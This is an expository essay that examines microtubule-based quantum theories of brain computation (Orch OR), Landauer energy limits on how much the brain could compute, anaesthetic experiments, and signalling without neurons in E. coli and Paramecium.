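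Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of whole firing neurons are implausible, and say that no current quantum theory of the brain relies on them. Their main objection is that the kink isn't part of Orch OR, which concerns superpositions of a tubulin's shape. In that theory the two versions of each atomic nucleus need to be only about a nucleus's width apart, some 10^-15 metres. They also replace the kink's charge with tubulin's dipole and allow for the weakening of electric fields inside the cell:

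τ ~ 4πε₀εa⁴√(mkT) / (3qps)

This gives 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, eight or nine orders of magnitude longer than Tegmark's estimate. They also propose that a gel of actin, another structural protein, surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the water there. They calculate that superpositions could last 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds if this kept disturbances ten times further away. The gel would turn liquid between computations to let signals in and out. They add that a supply of energy might sustain the quantum state, as it does in a laser.

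About seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude come from the smaller separation, and that choice creates a difficulty for the theory. Two shapes that differ by the width of a nucleus have almost identical electric fields, so switching between them would hardly affect neighbouring tubulins. Hagan and colleagues also mention a shape change that moves the protein's mass by a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or about 0.2 nanometres. Since τ is inversely proportional to s, a separation that large would cut their first estimate to a nanosecond or less. Orch OR thus needs the two shapes to be different enough to act as a switch but similar enough to have nearly the same effect on nearby ions.

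Hagan and colleagues also object that both formulas make superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, whereas experience with quantum devices suggests the opposite. The square root of T appears because Tegmark gave the ion the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum mechanics allows for its thermal motion, and this uncertainty shrinks as the temperature rises. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, replied that the objection considers the wrong temperature range. A formula intended for warm tissue need not hold near absolute zero, so its failure there would not refute the estimate at 37°C.

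Ma and Wang report that the 2014 version of Orch OR requires superpositions to last only 10^-7 seconds, compared with 25 milliseconds in the original. Because a faster collapse needs more mass, the number of tubulins that must share one superposition rose from 2 × 10^10 to about 10^15, roughly one in 10,000 of the brain's total. A superposition is easier to sustain for the shorter time, but it has to extend over many more cells.

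The dispute still rests on competing calculations because, according to Echternach, nobody has directly measured the decoherence time in an intact microtubule. It doesn't affect every quantum theory of mind. Henry Stapp's reply to Tegmark, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), accepts rapid decoherence and builds on it, but the effects it describes are not those of a quantum computer.

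### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Several recent papers cite superradiance as evidence that quantum effects survive in microtubules at room temperature. The measurements come from Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, which Kurian also used for his count of light emissions. Babcock's team bought purified tubulin and ready-made microtubules from pig brain, dissolved them, shone ultraviolet light on them and measured the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that are re-emitted. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophan molecules, which emit most of the light.

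| Sample | Quantum yield at 280 nm | Quantum yield at 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Separate tubulins | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

The yield rose by about two-thirds at the first wavelength and about a third at the second when tubulins were part of a microtubule. Microtubules scatter light, which complicates the measurement, so their figures are averages of a value corrected for scattering and an uncorrected one. Superradiance would produce this increase, because molecules that emit faster lose less energy in other ways. A drop in those other losses alone would also raise the yield. Babcock and colleagues consider this unlikely, but they didn't measure how quickly the molecules emitted light, and that measurement would help to distinguish the two explanations.

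The larger numbers in the paper come from simulations. Bundles of microtubules like those in an axon have a calculated emission rate up to 7,000 times that of a single tryptophan. For a centriole, a barrel of microtubules that helps to organise cell division, the rate is about 3,600 times that of a single tryptophan. That figure falls to about 20 when the simulation includes random variation between molecules comparable to thermal energy at room temperature.

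Superradiance involves electrons that share the energy of an absorbed photon, and the brightest simulated states last only hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so it differs from a tubulin in a superposition of two shapes. The experiment used a lamp, whereas the proposed source of ultraviolet light in living cells is the extremely faint glow that some chemical reactions give off. Babcock and colleagues say the link between this glow, the cell's metabolism and tryptophan networks is far from clear. Nothing in the experiment supplied an input, applied a rule to it or produced an output that a neuron could use.

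Kalra and colleagues measured something closer to signalling, the distance that absorbed energy travels between tryptophans. The paper *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives their result as 6.6 nanometres in microtubules, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang think the distance would be hard to explain by ordinary hopping of energy from molecule to molecule. But it is shorter than one tubulin, so the energy typically gets no further than the neighbouring tubulin. The anaesthetics shortened the distance by 12 to 15%, and it isn't obvious why so small a change would switch off a computation.

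### Inputs from synapses and effects on spikes

Learning seems to alter the proteins attached to microtubules. Mershin and colleagues cite work by Nancy Woolf, who found that rats' brains broke down MAP-2, one of these proteins, after the animals learned an association. They propose that the pattern of attached proteins is the memory itself and tunes the microtubule as fingers tune a guitar string. Their theory requires the proteins to move to new positions, and they acknowledge that nobody had conclusively shown this. A neuron might also break down MAP-2 when it remodels its dendrites, since the protein helps hold the dendrites' microtubules in place.

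Changes of this kind are also much slower than the switching assumed in the count. Even a single synaptic signal lasts milliseconds, and at Hameroff's rates a tubulin would update between 10,000 and a million times in that period. The lattice would have to preserve the effect of the input through all those updates despite constant disturbance from heat.

The most direct evidence that microtubules affect spikes also comes from Bandyopadhyay's group. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, summarise two of the group's findings in cultured neurons. Megahertz and gigahertz oscillations from microtubules matched firing in the same neuron and in others more closely than membrane voltages did, and electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies changed the voltage difference between neighbouring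 cells. Ma and Wang consider this work important support for the idea that the resonances have a function, but say other researchers still have to establish how stable and reproducible the resonances are in an intact brain.

If the findings hold up, electrical activity in microtubules can influence a neuron's voltage. The activity would then be relevant to a model of the brain, but the model might need only one extra term to include it, rather than a simulation of every tubulin. To show that microtubules compute, an experiment would have to give a neuron the same synaptic inputs while changing only the pattern of tubulin states, and find that the neuron's spikes depended on the pattern.

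### What microtubules do for a neuron

Such a test is difficult because neurons depend on microtubules for so much else. Microtubules are the main scaffold of an axon, which in large animals can be more than a metre long. The cell body makes most of the proteins that the far end needs, and motor proteins carry them there along the microtubules. Motors called kinesins mostly carry cargo outwards, including materials for synapses and the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. Another motor, dynein, brings worn-out parts and chemical signals back. In dendrites, microtubules support the branches and deliver the receptors that synapses use to detect incoming signals.

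A fault in this transport system would impair thought even if tubulins computed nothing. A nerve ending with too few mitochondria runs short of ATP, the molecule that powers most work in the cell. It then can't refill and reuse the small packets that release its neurotransmitter, so an arriving spike has less effect on the next cell. If transport is interrupted for longer, the synapse loses proteins that it can't replace, and the axon may eventually degenerate. A standard model of the brain can represent these effects by weakening or removing synapses, which needs no additional arithmetic.

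The same reasoning applies to Alzheimer's disease, which Mershin and colleagues mention as a hint that microtubules store memories. In the disease, the protein tau picks up too many phosphate groups and detaches from microtubules, and tangles build up in proportion to how long and how severely the patient has been ill. We would expect memory loss if microtubules stored memories, but also if they only kept synapses supplied.

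### Anaesthetics and drugs that bind microtubules

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum activity in microtubules, and its supporters expect drugs that stabilise microtubules to make anaesthetics less effective. Khan and colleagues tested this on eight male rats. Each rat breathed 4% isoflurane in 14 sessions, and the experimenters timed how long it took to lose the righting reflex, the tendency of an animal placed on its back to turn over. After three to six sessions, the rat received epothilone B, a stabilising drug that reaches the brain. The experimenters timing the reflex didn't know when the rat had received the drug.

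Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose the reflex after the drug. The average increase was 69 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Without eight unusual readings, the interval was 13 to 43 seconds.

The sessions with the drug always came after those without it, which is a weakness because rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. In a separate group of four rats that never received the drug, the time to lose the reflex also rose by 69 seconds, but over about 70 days, compared with up to 22 days after the first dose in the main experiment. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could explain at most 40 seconds of the delay in the main group, and so not all of it. But 40 seconds would cover almost the entire range that remains when the unusual readings are excluded. A parallel group of rats given dummy injections throughout, on the same schedule, would have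 largely shown whether tolerance caused the delay.

A larger experiment on mice, reported in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), gave mixed results. Li, You and Martyn gave groups of 11 or 12 mice a drug for at least two weeks and compared them with mice given salt water. They raised the isoflurane concentration in steps to find the level at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

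| Drug | Concentration with the drug | Concentration with salt water |
|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D and paclitaxel both stabilise microtubules, yet mice on epothilone D needed less isoflurane and mice on paclitaxel needed slightly more. Neither drug significantly changed how quickly the mice lost the reflex at a fixed isoflurane concentration, the measure that had changed in the rats. Morphine produced the most resistance to isoflurane. It is an opioid that acts on receptors in the cell membrane, although Li and colleagues note that opioids affect microtubules too.

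The figures from Li and colleagues support some interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane in mice. They don't support the prediction that stabilising microtubules protects against anaesthesia, because the drug most similar to the one given to the rats had the opposite effect. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, since the species, doses and length of treatment differed. Supporters have interpreted the mouse work generously. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, writes in *Conscious active inference II* that a study in mice "dramatically confirmed" the interaction. Ma and Wang say that mouse experiments broadly replicated the rat result.

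Isoflurane also has well-documented effects on other parts of the cell. The 2025 paper *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that changing a single amino acid in RyR1, a calcium channel inside cells, made mice resistant to the drug. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026), isoflurane also interferes with mitochondria, which lowers the supply of ATP in nerve endings and disrupts the recycling of the vesicles that release neurotransmitters.

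Anaesthetics may act through microtubules without affecting any computation in them. Khan and colleagues concede that isoflurane bound to microtubules could slow transport and so weaken synapses, though they prefer the quantum explanation. *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity* (Dubey, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reports that zebrafish larvae lacking one of the kinesins that move mitochondria were more sensitive than normal larvae to propofol and etomidate, less sensitive to dexmedetomidine, and no different in their sensitivity to ketamine. In neurons from normal fish, propofol slowed the mitochondria travelling outwards along the axon, and etomidate slowed them in both directions.

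## What the brain's energy supply permits

Nobody has measured how often tubulins switch in a living neuron, but physics limits how much switching the brain could power. The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives an upper limit on the number of bits it can erase each second, whichever parts of the cell erase them.

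### Landauer's principle

Suppose a device stores one bit and is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the device's entropy, which for equally likely states is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of their number:

k ln 2 − k ln 1 = k ln 2

Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the device loses. Temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Surroundings at temperature T therefore have to absorb a minimum amount of heat:

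E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Cold air outside the head doesn't reduce the energy required, because the heat has to leave through the blood and skull. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) dates the first experimental confirmation of the principle to 2012. That experiment used a microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, one for each value of the bit.

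Dividing 20 watts by 3 × 10^-21 joules gives about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, the upper limit Carlsmith uses. This limit assumes that the brain uses all its energy to erase bits, although by loose estimates some 40% goes to housekeeping such as making proteins and fats. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.66 watts it assigns to electrical spiking in the cortex, and gets 1.2 × 10^21 erasures per second.

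Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22. He puts the Landauer limit at body temperature at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. This is probably a mistake, and correcting it lowers his ceiling to 7 × 10^21.

David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts the calculation as a first estimate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he cautions that a rigorous version would be a large research project, because the brain constantly takes in new information and its bits are correlated. He still considers the ceiling a serious problem for the view that matching the brain takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s.

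### The power needed for 10^27 switches

Hameroff's microtubule figure is far above the ceiling. If each switch erases one bit, the power required is:

10^27 switches per second × 3 × 10^-21 joules = 3 × 10^6 watts

This is 3 megawatts, about 150,000 times the brain's supply. Advocates have proposed other totals from 10^25 to 10^28, the highest of which Nanopoulos also gives. These would need between 30 kilowatts and 30 megawatts.

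The loss of one bit per switch is an assumption, but the 1990 automaton does discard information. Many arrangements of a tubulin's neighbours lead to the same next state, so the new state isn't enough to identify the arrangement that produced it. Correlations between neighbours could bring the average loss below one bit per update, but it would have to be less than 1/150,000 of a bit for the computation to fit within 20 watts.

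The brain's energy supply would permit slower switching. With 10^7 tubulins per neuron, each switching 650 times a second (the fastest vibration Hameroff cited in 2001), the minimum power for the whole brain is about 2 watts. The energy argument therefore rules out irreversible switching at the claimed rate, but doesn't show whether tubulins switch at all.

### The ATP budget

Cells get most of the energy they use from splitting ATP molecules. Each releases about 20 kT, and a cell makes about 31 of them from one molecule of glucose, according to *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*. At the Landauer limit, one ATP molecule could power at most 29 bit erasures.

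Craddock, Tuszynski and Hameroff (2012) estimate in *Cytoskeletal Signaling* that the brain uses 5 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, or about five billion per neuron. This is generous, since at 20 kT each they would release 43 watts, about twice the brain's power use. Carlsmith's rough maximum is 2 × 10^20 per second, or two billion per neuron. Hameroff's count implies 10^16 switches per neuron per second, so each ATP molecule would have to drive between two million and five million of them.

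Human neurons don't seem to have an unusually large energy supply that might make up the difference. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans.

Craddock and colleagues propose a much slower process that the supply could support. In their model, an enzyme called CaMKII stores memories by attaching phosphate groups to tubulins, at a cost of one ATP per bit:

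100 calcium signals per second × 100 enzyme subunits per synapse × 10^4 synapses = 10^8 ATP per neuron per second

For the whole brain this comes to 10^19 bits per second, a hundred million times less than 10^27, and uses about 2% of the energy supply. Craddock and colleagues describe these stored patterns as a background that programs the faster automaton, so the automaton would need its own energy.

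### Switching driven by heat

A tubulin could also change shape without using any ATP, by absorbing energy from the random motion of surrounding molecules and later releasing it. But at equilibrium each such change happens as often in reverse, so a calculation that relied on them would go backwards as often as forwards.

To follow a rule, a tubulin's neighbours must make the correct state lower in energy than the wrong one. If the difference is ΔE, heat will put the tubulin in the wrong state with probability

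1 / (1 + e^(ΔE/kT))

If a tubulin's two states differ in energy by 1 kT, comparable to the estimated interaction between adjacent tubulins, the tubulin is in the wrong state 27% of the time. A difference of 10 kT reduces this to about one in 22,000. But if a tubulin released 10 kT as heat at every update, 10^27 updates per second would require 43 megawatts. The synchronised oscillations that Hameroff proposes as the automaton's clock also need a steady input of energy, which must come from the brain's same 20-watt supply.

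### Reversible and quantum computing

Under Landauer's principle, a computer must dissipate energy only when it loses information. An operation is logically reversible if its output is enough to reconstruct its input. Adding 58 and 23 to get 81 is irreversible, because other pairs also add up to 81, but a computer that keeps the 23 alongside the 81 can recover the 58. In principle, a computer can perform any computation in reversible steps. It saves the intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the steps backwards, which clears the intermediate results from memory without losing information.

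Wolpert thinks this saves no energy if the machine will be reused, since it must eventually erase its old input and everything else it has stored. Riedel disagrees. He accepts that erasing inputs and outputs takes energy, but says that the intermediate results of most interesting computations take up far more memory, and that a method Charles Bennett published in 1989 avoids erasing them while making the computation only two or three times slower. In his view, Landauer's principle doesn't strictly limit the number of steps a brain could perform.

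The physical machinery must also waste almost no energy. Dividing 20 watts among 10^27 switching events per second leaves 2 × 10^-26 joules for each, about 1/200,000 of kT. The review *Fundamental Limits in Dissipative Processes during Computation* concludes that resetting a memory always dissipates energy, and that logic operations can in principle dissipate none, but only if they run extremely slowly. Even at Hameroff's slower rate, each tubulin would switch every hundred nanoseconds.

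Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratory, sees no evidence that biology does anything similar. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he points out that engineers can use inertia to send signals with very little energy loss, whereas the brain relies on diffusion, and that most biological signalling wastes a lot of energy. He doesn't rule out that some chemical reactions close to equilibrium contribute to thought while using less than kT per step, but he expects that any such reactions would have only a small effect on the work needed to simulate a brain.

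Quantum computation is reversible until a measurement or a collapse, and some supporters treat the energy shortfall as evidence that the brain uses it. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites research concluding that classical processes could not support the brain's sub-neuronal processing on 20 watts. The shortfall exists only if that processing happens at the claimed rate, which the argument assumes.

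Quantum processing would also require energy. According to the same paper, cells must keep using energy to maintain quantum coherence, and Sandberg notes that both quantum and reversible computers need energy for error correction. Any quantum computation in microtubules would also have to finish before decoherence destroyed it. Defending the 10^27 figure requires a new model of the microtubule, with a reversible rule and almost no friction, because the 1990 automaton has neither.

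### How close the brain comes to the limit

The signalling neuroscientists have measured is far from the limit. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that cells in the blowfly's retina use about 10,000 ATP molecules to send one bit across a chemical synapse, and one to ten million to send it by spikes or graded changes in voltage. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives a similar figure for synapses and a higher one for learning.

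| Event | Energy, in units of kT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One tubulin switch, if 10^27 per second share 20 watts | 0.000005 | Calculated from Hameroff's figure |
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.69 | Landauer's formula |
| Splitting one ATP | 20–25 | Craddock and colleagues; Carlsmith |
| Sending one bit across a synapse | about 10^5 | *Information thermodynamics* |
| Storing one bit in a synapse by learning | about 5 × 10^6 | *Information thermodynamics* |
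| One spike in the cortex | 10^10–10^11 | Carlsmith |

Much of the brain's energy goes into moving information. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate this energy from the energy used for computation and still find that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the physical minimum per bit. Sandberg estimates a larger gap. In one simple model, a neuron loses about one bit per spike, or 10^11 bits per second across the brain. Erasing bits at that rate would take 3 × 10^-10 watts at the Landauer limit, eleven orders of magnitude less than the brain uses.

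Researchers are still revising their estimates of how much energy each process uses. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, so earlier estimates of the energy used by spikes were too high. Those estimates may also have been too low for recycling the packets that hold neurotransmitter. These corrections change each process's estimated share of the brain's energy but not the total supply. Neurons seem to become less accurate when energy is short. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* reports that synaptic currents in mice needed 29% less ATP after food restriction.

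Some molecular machines use energy much more efficiently than neurons. Wolpert says that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. Even at that efficiency, 10^27 operations per second would take about 300 megawatts.

One group of researchers thinks the brain has almost reached the limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the minimum power for the brain's computing at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, an efficiency of 79%. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* calculates the 2.37 watts by taking 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second from the researchers' own model and assuming that each operation erases 128 bits. With 10^15 operations per second that each erase 8 bits, the same method gives a minimum of 0.00002 watts. The high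 efficiency depends on a high estimate of how much the brain computes, so it can't be used as evidence for that estimate.

AI forecasters have had a similar argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit on computation. The blogger Jacob Cannell rejected this, arguing that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to Cannell. If Cannell is right, the brain is efficient at what it does, but its energy supply permits far fewer than 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

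### From bit erasures to FLOP/s

Converting a limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires further assumptions. An ordinary FLOP combines two n-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least n bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power and temperature could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Existing designs for digital multipliers also erase bits in intermediate steps, about 8n² for each multiplication. For 8-bit numbers, this is about 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to around 10^19 FLOP/s.

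These figures limit how much a computer can do on 20 watts, but the brain may not work like such a computer. Carlsmith adds mortar to his bridge analogy. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks will be enough for a new one, provided that the old bridge was also brick. If it was steel, we can infer little from the amount of mortar. Factoring the product of two primes is a real example of the same problem. The product and its prime factors determine each other, so factoring need not erase any information, yet a computer needs many FLOPs to do it.

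Carlsmith can convert erasures to FLOP/s only if the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. Riedel finds both claims plausible. He argues that perception consists largely of throwing information away, as when the brain reduces the light from trillions of photons to a decision to dodge left or right. But he assumes that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much extra work, and he thinks there is a small chance that it can't.

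Carlsmith is more persuaded by an argument from how much energy the brain's parts use. If each useful operation dissipates at least 0.69 kT, and one FLOP can replace it, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, whether or not the operation erases information. If each operation needs at least one ATP molecule, the figure falls to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATPs to do the equivalent of a FLOP, which would reduce the figure to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

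He concludes that a requirement above 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. His strongest arguments concern wasteful biological hardware and hardly use Landauer's principle, so they give no particular reason to set the limit at 0.69 kT. They also might not apply to some very efficient process that nobody has identified. The ceiling is about seven million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough, so slower chemistry inside neurons could raise that estimate a great deal without exceeding the ceiling.

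## How single cells swim, feed and walk without neurons

The brain's energy supply leaves room for slower computation inside cells, and much of Hameroff's evidence that cells compute comes from organisms with no brain at all. A paramecium, a single-celled pond dweller, swims, steers around obstacles and finds bacteria to eat. In his 2001 essay, *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, Hameroff credits these abilities to the cell's internal skeleton and asks, "Are such protozoa more intelligent than neurons?" His argument has five steps:

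1. Protozoa, single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*, behave adaptively. They swim, find food and learn.
2. They have no nervous system and no synapses.
3. Like other cells, they contain about 10^7 tubulins.
4. Microtubules therefore do the processing behind the behaviour.
5. Neurons contain microtubules too, so each neuron must do at least as much processing internally.

Biologists accept that protozoa behave adaptively without synapses. To conclude from this that microtubules do the processing, one would have to show that nothing else in the cell could connect a stimulus to a movement. Biologists have traced that connection in several organisms, in some cases molecule by molecule.

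The argument is about processing, not consciousness. Hameroff himself doubts that a paramecium is conscious, because Penrose's formula would require 10^7 tubulins to stay in superposition for 50 seconds.

Hameroff estimates that each cell performs 10^16 operations per second. If a computer can reproduce a cell's behaviour with far fewer, that behaviour would not be evidence that the cell's tubulins switch at that rate, though they still might.

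### How E. coli remembers the last few seconds

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food without microtubules. It has a distant relative of tubulin, FtsZ, which forms a ring where the cell divides. Its flagella, the long filaments that propel it, are made of a different protein, and a rotary motor turns each one from its base.

When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run" that lasts about a second. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a random direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, the bacterium steers by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the cell tumbles less, so runs toward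 the chemical last longer.

*Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes how the signal reaches the motors. Receptors in the membrane hold an enzyme called CheA, which attaches a phosphate group to itself and then passes it to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

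The memory consists of methyl groups, small clusters of atoms that one enzyme attaches to the receptors and another removes. Each receptor has four sites for them. Methyl groups counteract the attractant's effect, but the enzymes add them slowly. The amount of bound attractant therefore reflects the present concentration, while the number of methyl groups reflects the recent concentration, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two.

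Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010), in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion*, reduce this system to a few variables. If a is the fraction of receptors that are active and m is the average number of methyl groups per receptor, then

dm/dt = k_R(1 − a) − k_B·a

The first enzyme adds methyl groups only to inactive receptors, at rate k_R, and the second removes them only from active ones, at rate k_B. When the methylation level m stops changing, receptor activity is a = k_R / (k_R + k_B). This value doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant, so receptor activity returns to the same level after the concentration changes, and the cell can detect the next change.

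In simulations, model cells climbed at a constant speed when the concentration rose exponentially with distance, so they were responding to proportional changes. This held over a more than hundredfold range of concentrations. Without adjusting any parameters, Jiang and colleagues also matched the model to classic experiments in which bacteria swim into a thin tube of attractant.

The model tracks the methyl groups, receptor activity, the cell's position and direction, and whether it is running or tumbling. An update might take about 100 FLOPs, and 100 updates per second would be enough to resolve a tumble. Modelling the bacterium's search for food would therefore take roughly 10^4 FLOP/s.

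*E. coli* therefore has sensors, a short-term memory and a rule for using them, but no synapses or microtubules. Hameroff could reply that a bacterium is much simpler than a protozoan, and that protozoa may use their microtubules for things bacteria can't do.

### How Paramecium avoids obstacles

*Paramecium*, one of Hameroff's favourite examples, is a tenth to a third of a millimetre long and swims about a millimetre per second by beating thousands of cilia. When it meets an obstacle, it swims backwards for a fraction of a second, turns and sets off in a new direction. Biologists call this the avoiding reaction. Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, reviews the evidence for how it works:

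1. Contact with the front of the cell opens channels in the membrane. Calcium flows in and raises the voltage inside the cell.
2. The higher voltage opens more calcium channels, which are in the cilia. This produces an action potential much like a neuron's spike.
3. The calcium concentration in the cilia rises from about 0.1 micromolar to more than 1 micromolar.
4. The calcium acts on the machinery that bends the cilia. Their power stroke reverses, and the cell swims backwards.
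5. Potassium flows out, which restores the voltage, and the cell removes the calcium. The cilia don't all recover at the same moment, so the cell turns before it swims forward again.

A touch on the rear opens potassium channels instead. The voltage falls, the cilia beat faster, and the cell escapes forwards.

The avoiding reaction also keeps the cell near food. More than a century ago, the zoologist Herbert Jennings watched paramecia gather in a drop of weak acid, which can be a sign of bacteria. They swam into the drop without reacting, then backed away whenever they reached its edge from the inside. Their own carbon dioxide makes the water slightly acidic, so they also attract one another.

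Brette describes this as trial and error. The spike produces the same kind of movement whatever the stimulus, and the direction of the turn is close to random because the cell spins as it swims. He attributes the complexity of the behaviour to the cell's encounters with its surroundings rather than to the complexity of the cell. A single event can trigger the reaction in *Paramecium*, while *E. coli* only changes how often it tumbles. Brette suggests that size may explain the difference, since *Paramecium* has at least a hundred times as much membrane, which makes its signals less noisy.

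### Separating the membrane from the microtubules

Two kinds of experiment show that the membrane controls the avoiding reaction. The first uses mutants that the geneticist Ching Kung named Pawns because, like the chess piece, they can't move backwards. According to *Novel Insights into the Development and Function of Cilia*, these cells lack a working calcium channel in their cilia and can't produce an action potential, although their potassium channels are normal.

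The Pawns' cilia can still reverse. Brette reports that when experimenters prod the front of a mutant that lacks working calcium channels in its cilia, only the cilia at that spot reverse, because calcium enters there through touch-sensitive channels. The mutant lacks the electrical signal that would reach the rest of its cilia.

*A Review for the Special Issue on Paramecium* describes two other mutations, both in calmodulin, a protein that senses calcium and helps control ion channels. Changes at one end of calmodulin make the cell swim backwards for too long, because a potassium channel doesn't restore the voltage quickly enough. Changes at the other end make the cell respond too little.

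The second kind of experiment bypasses the membrane. In 1972, Yutaka Naitoh and Hiroshi Kaneko treated paramecia with a detergent that made their membranes leak, so the cells could no longer maintain a voltage or control how much calcium entered. The cilia could still beat, and they reversed direction when Naitoh and Kaneko raised the calcium concentration above about 1 micromolar. In a later experiment, releasing calcium inside a few of a cell's cilia made only those cilia reverse.

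Each cilium contains nine pairs of microtubules arranged around a central pair, and motor proteins bend the cilium by making the pairs slide past each other. *Paramecium* couldn't swim without microtubules, so Hameroff is right that it swims by using its cytoskeleton, but the membrane determines when it changes direction.

The cilia don't need a controller to coordinate them either. They beat in waves that travel across the cell's surface. Brette attributes these waves to the water that each cilium pushes against its neighbours and to the flexible surface in which the cilia sit. Researchers once suspected that an electrical signal timed the waves, but the voltage is almost the same throughout the cell at any moment.

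The structure of the cilia also shows that 10^7 tubulins is too few for *Paramecium*. A cilium has nine pairs of microtubules and two central ones, which together contain 233 columns of tubulin. In a cilium 10 micrometres long, each column holds 1,250 tubulins, so there are about 290,000 per cilium and more than 10^9 in 4,000 cilia. If each tubulin switched a billion times per second, a paramecium would perform 10^18 operations per second, equal to the total given in Hameroff's 2001 essay for all the synapses in a human brain. The correction would shorten the time needed for a collapse in Penrose's theory from 50 seconds to about half a second, which weakens Hameroff's reason for doubting that the cell is conscious.

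### A model of a swimming paramecium

Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) modelled the whole sequence from stimulus to movement in *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”*. They held live cells still, injected current and recorded the voltage, while tiny particles in the water showed which way the cilia were beating. In some cells they removed the cilia, and with them the calcium channels, to measure one of the potassium currents separately.

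Their model calculates the voltage from the flow of ions, then the calcium concentration c in the cilia, and then the swimming speed:

v = −v_max + 2v_max / (1 + (c/K)²)

Here v_max is 500 micrometres per second and K is the concentration at which the cilia reverse. When c is close to zero, the cell swims forward at full speed. It stops when c equals K and swims backwards when c is higher. The recordings implied that K is about 2.4 micromolar, fairly close to the 1 micromolar in the detergent experiments.

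Elices and colleagues then simulated a hundred of these cells in a small space containing a disc. A repellent disc reduced the proportion of cells inside it from 19% to 7% in 20 seconds, and an attractive disc raised the proportion from 15% to 45%. The model contains no tubulin states, but its cells also climbed gradients and gathered in groups when they produced carbon dioxide.

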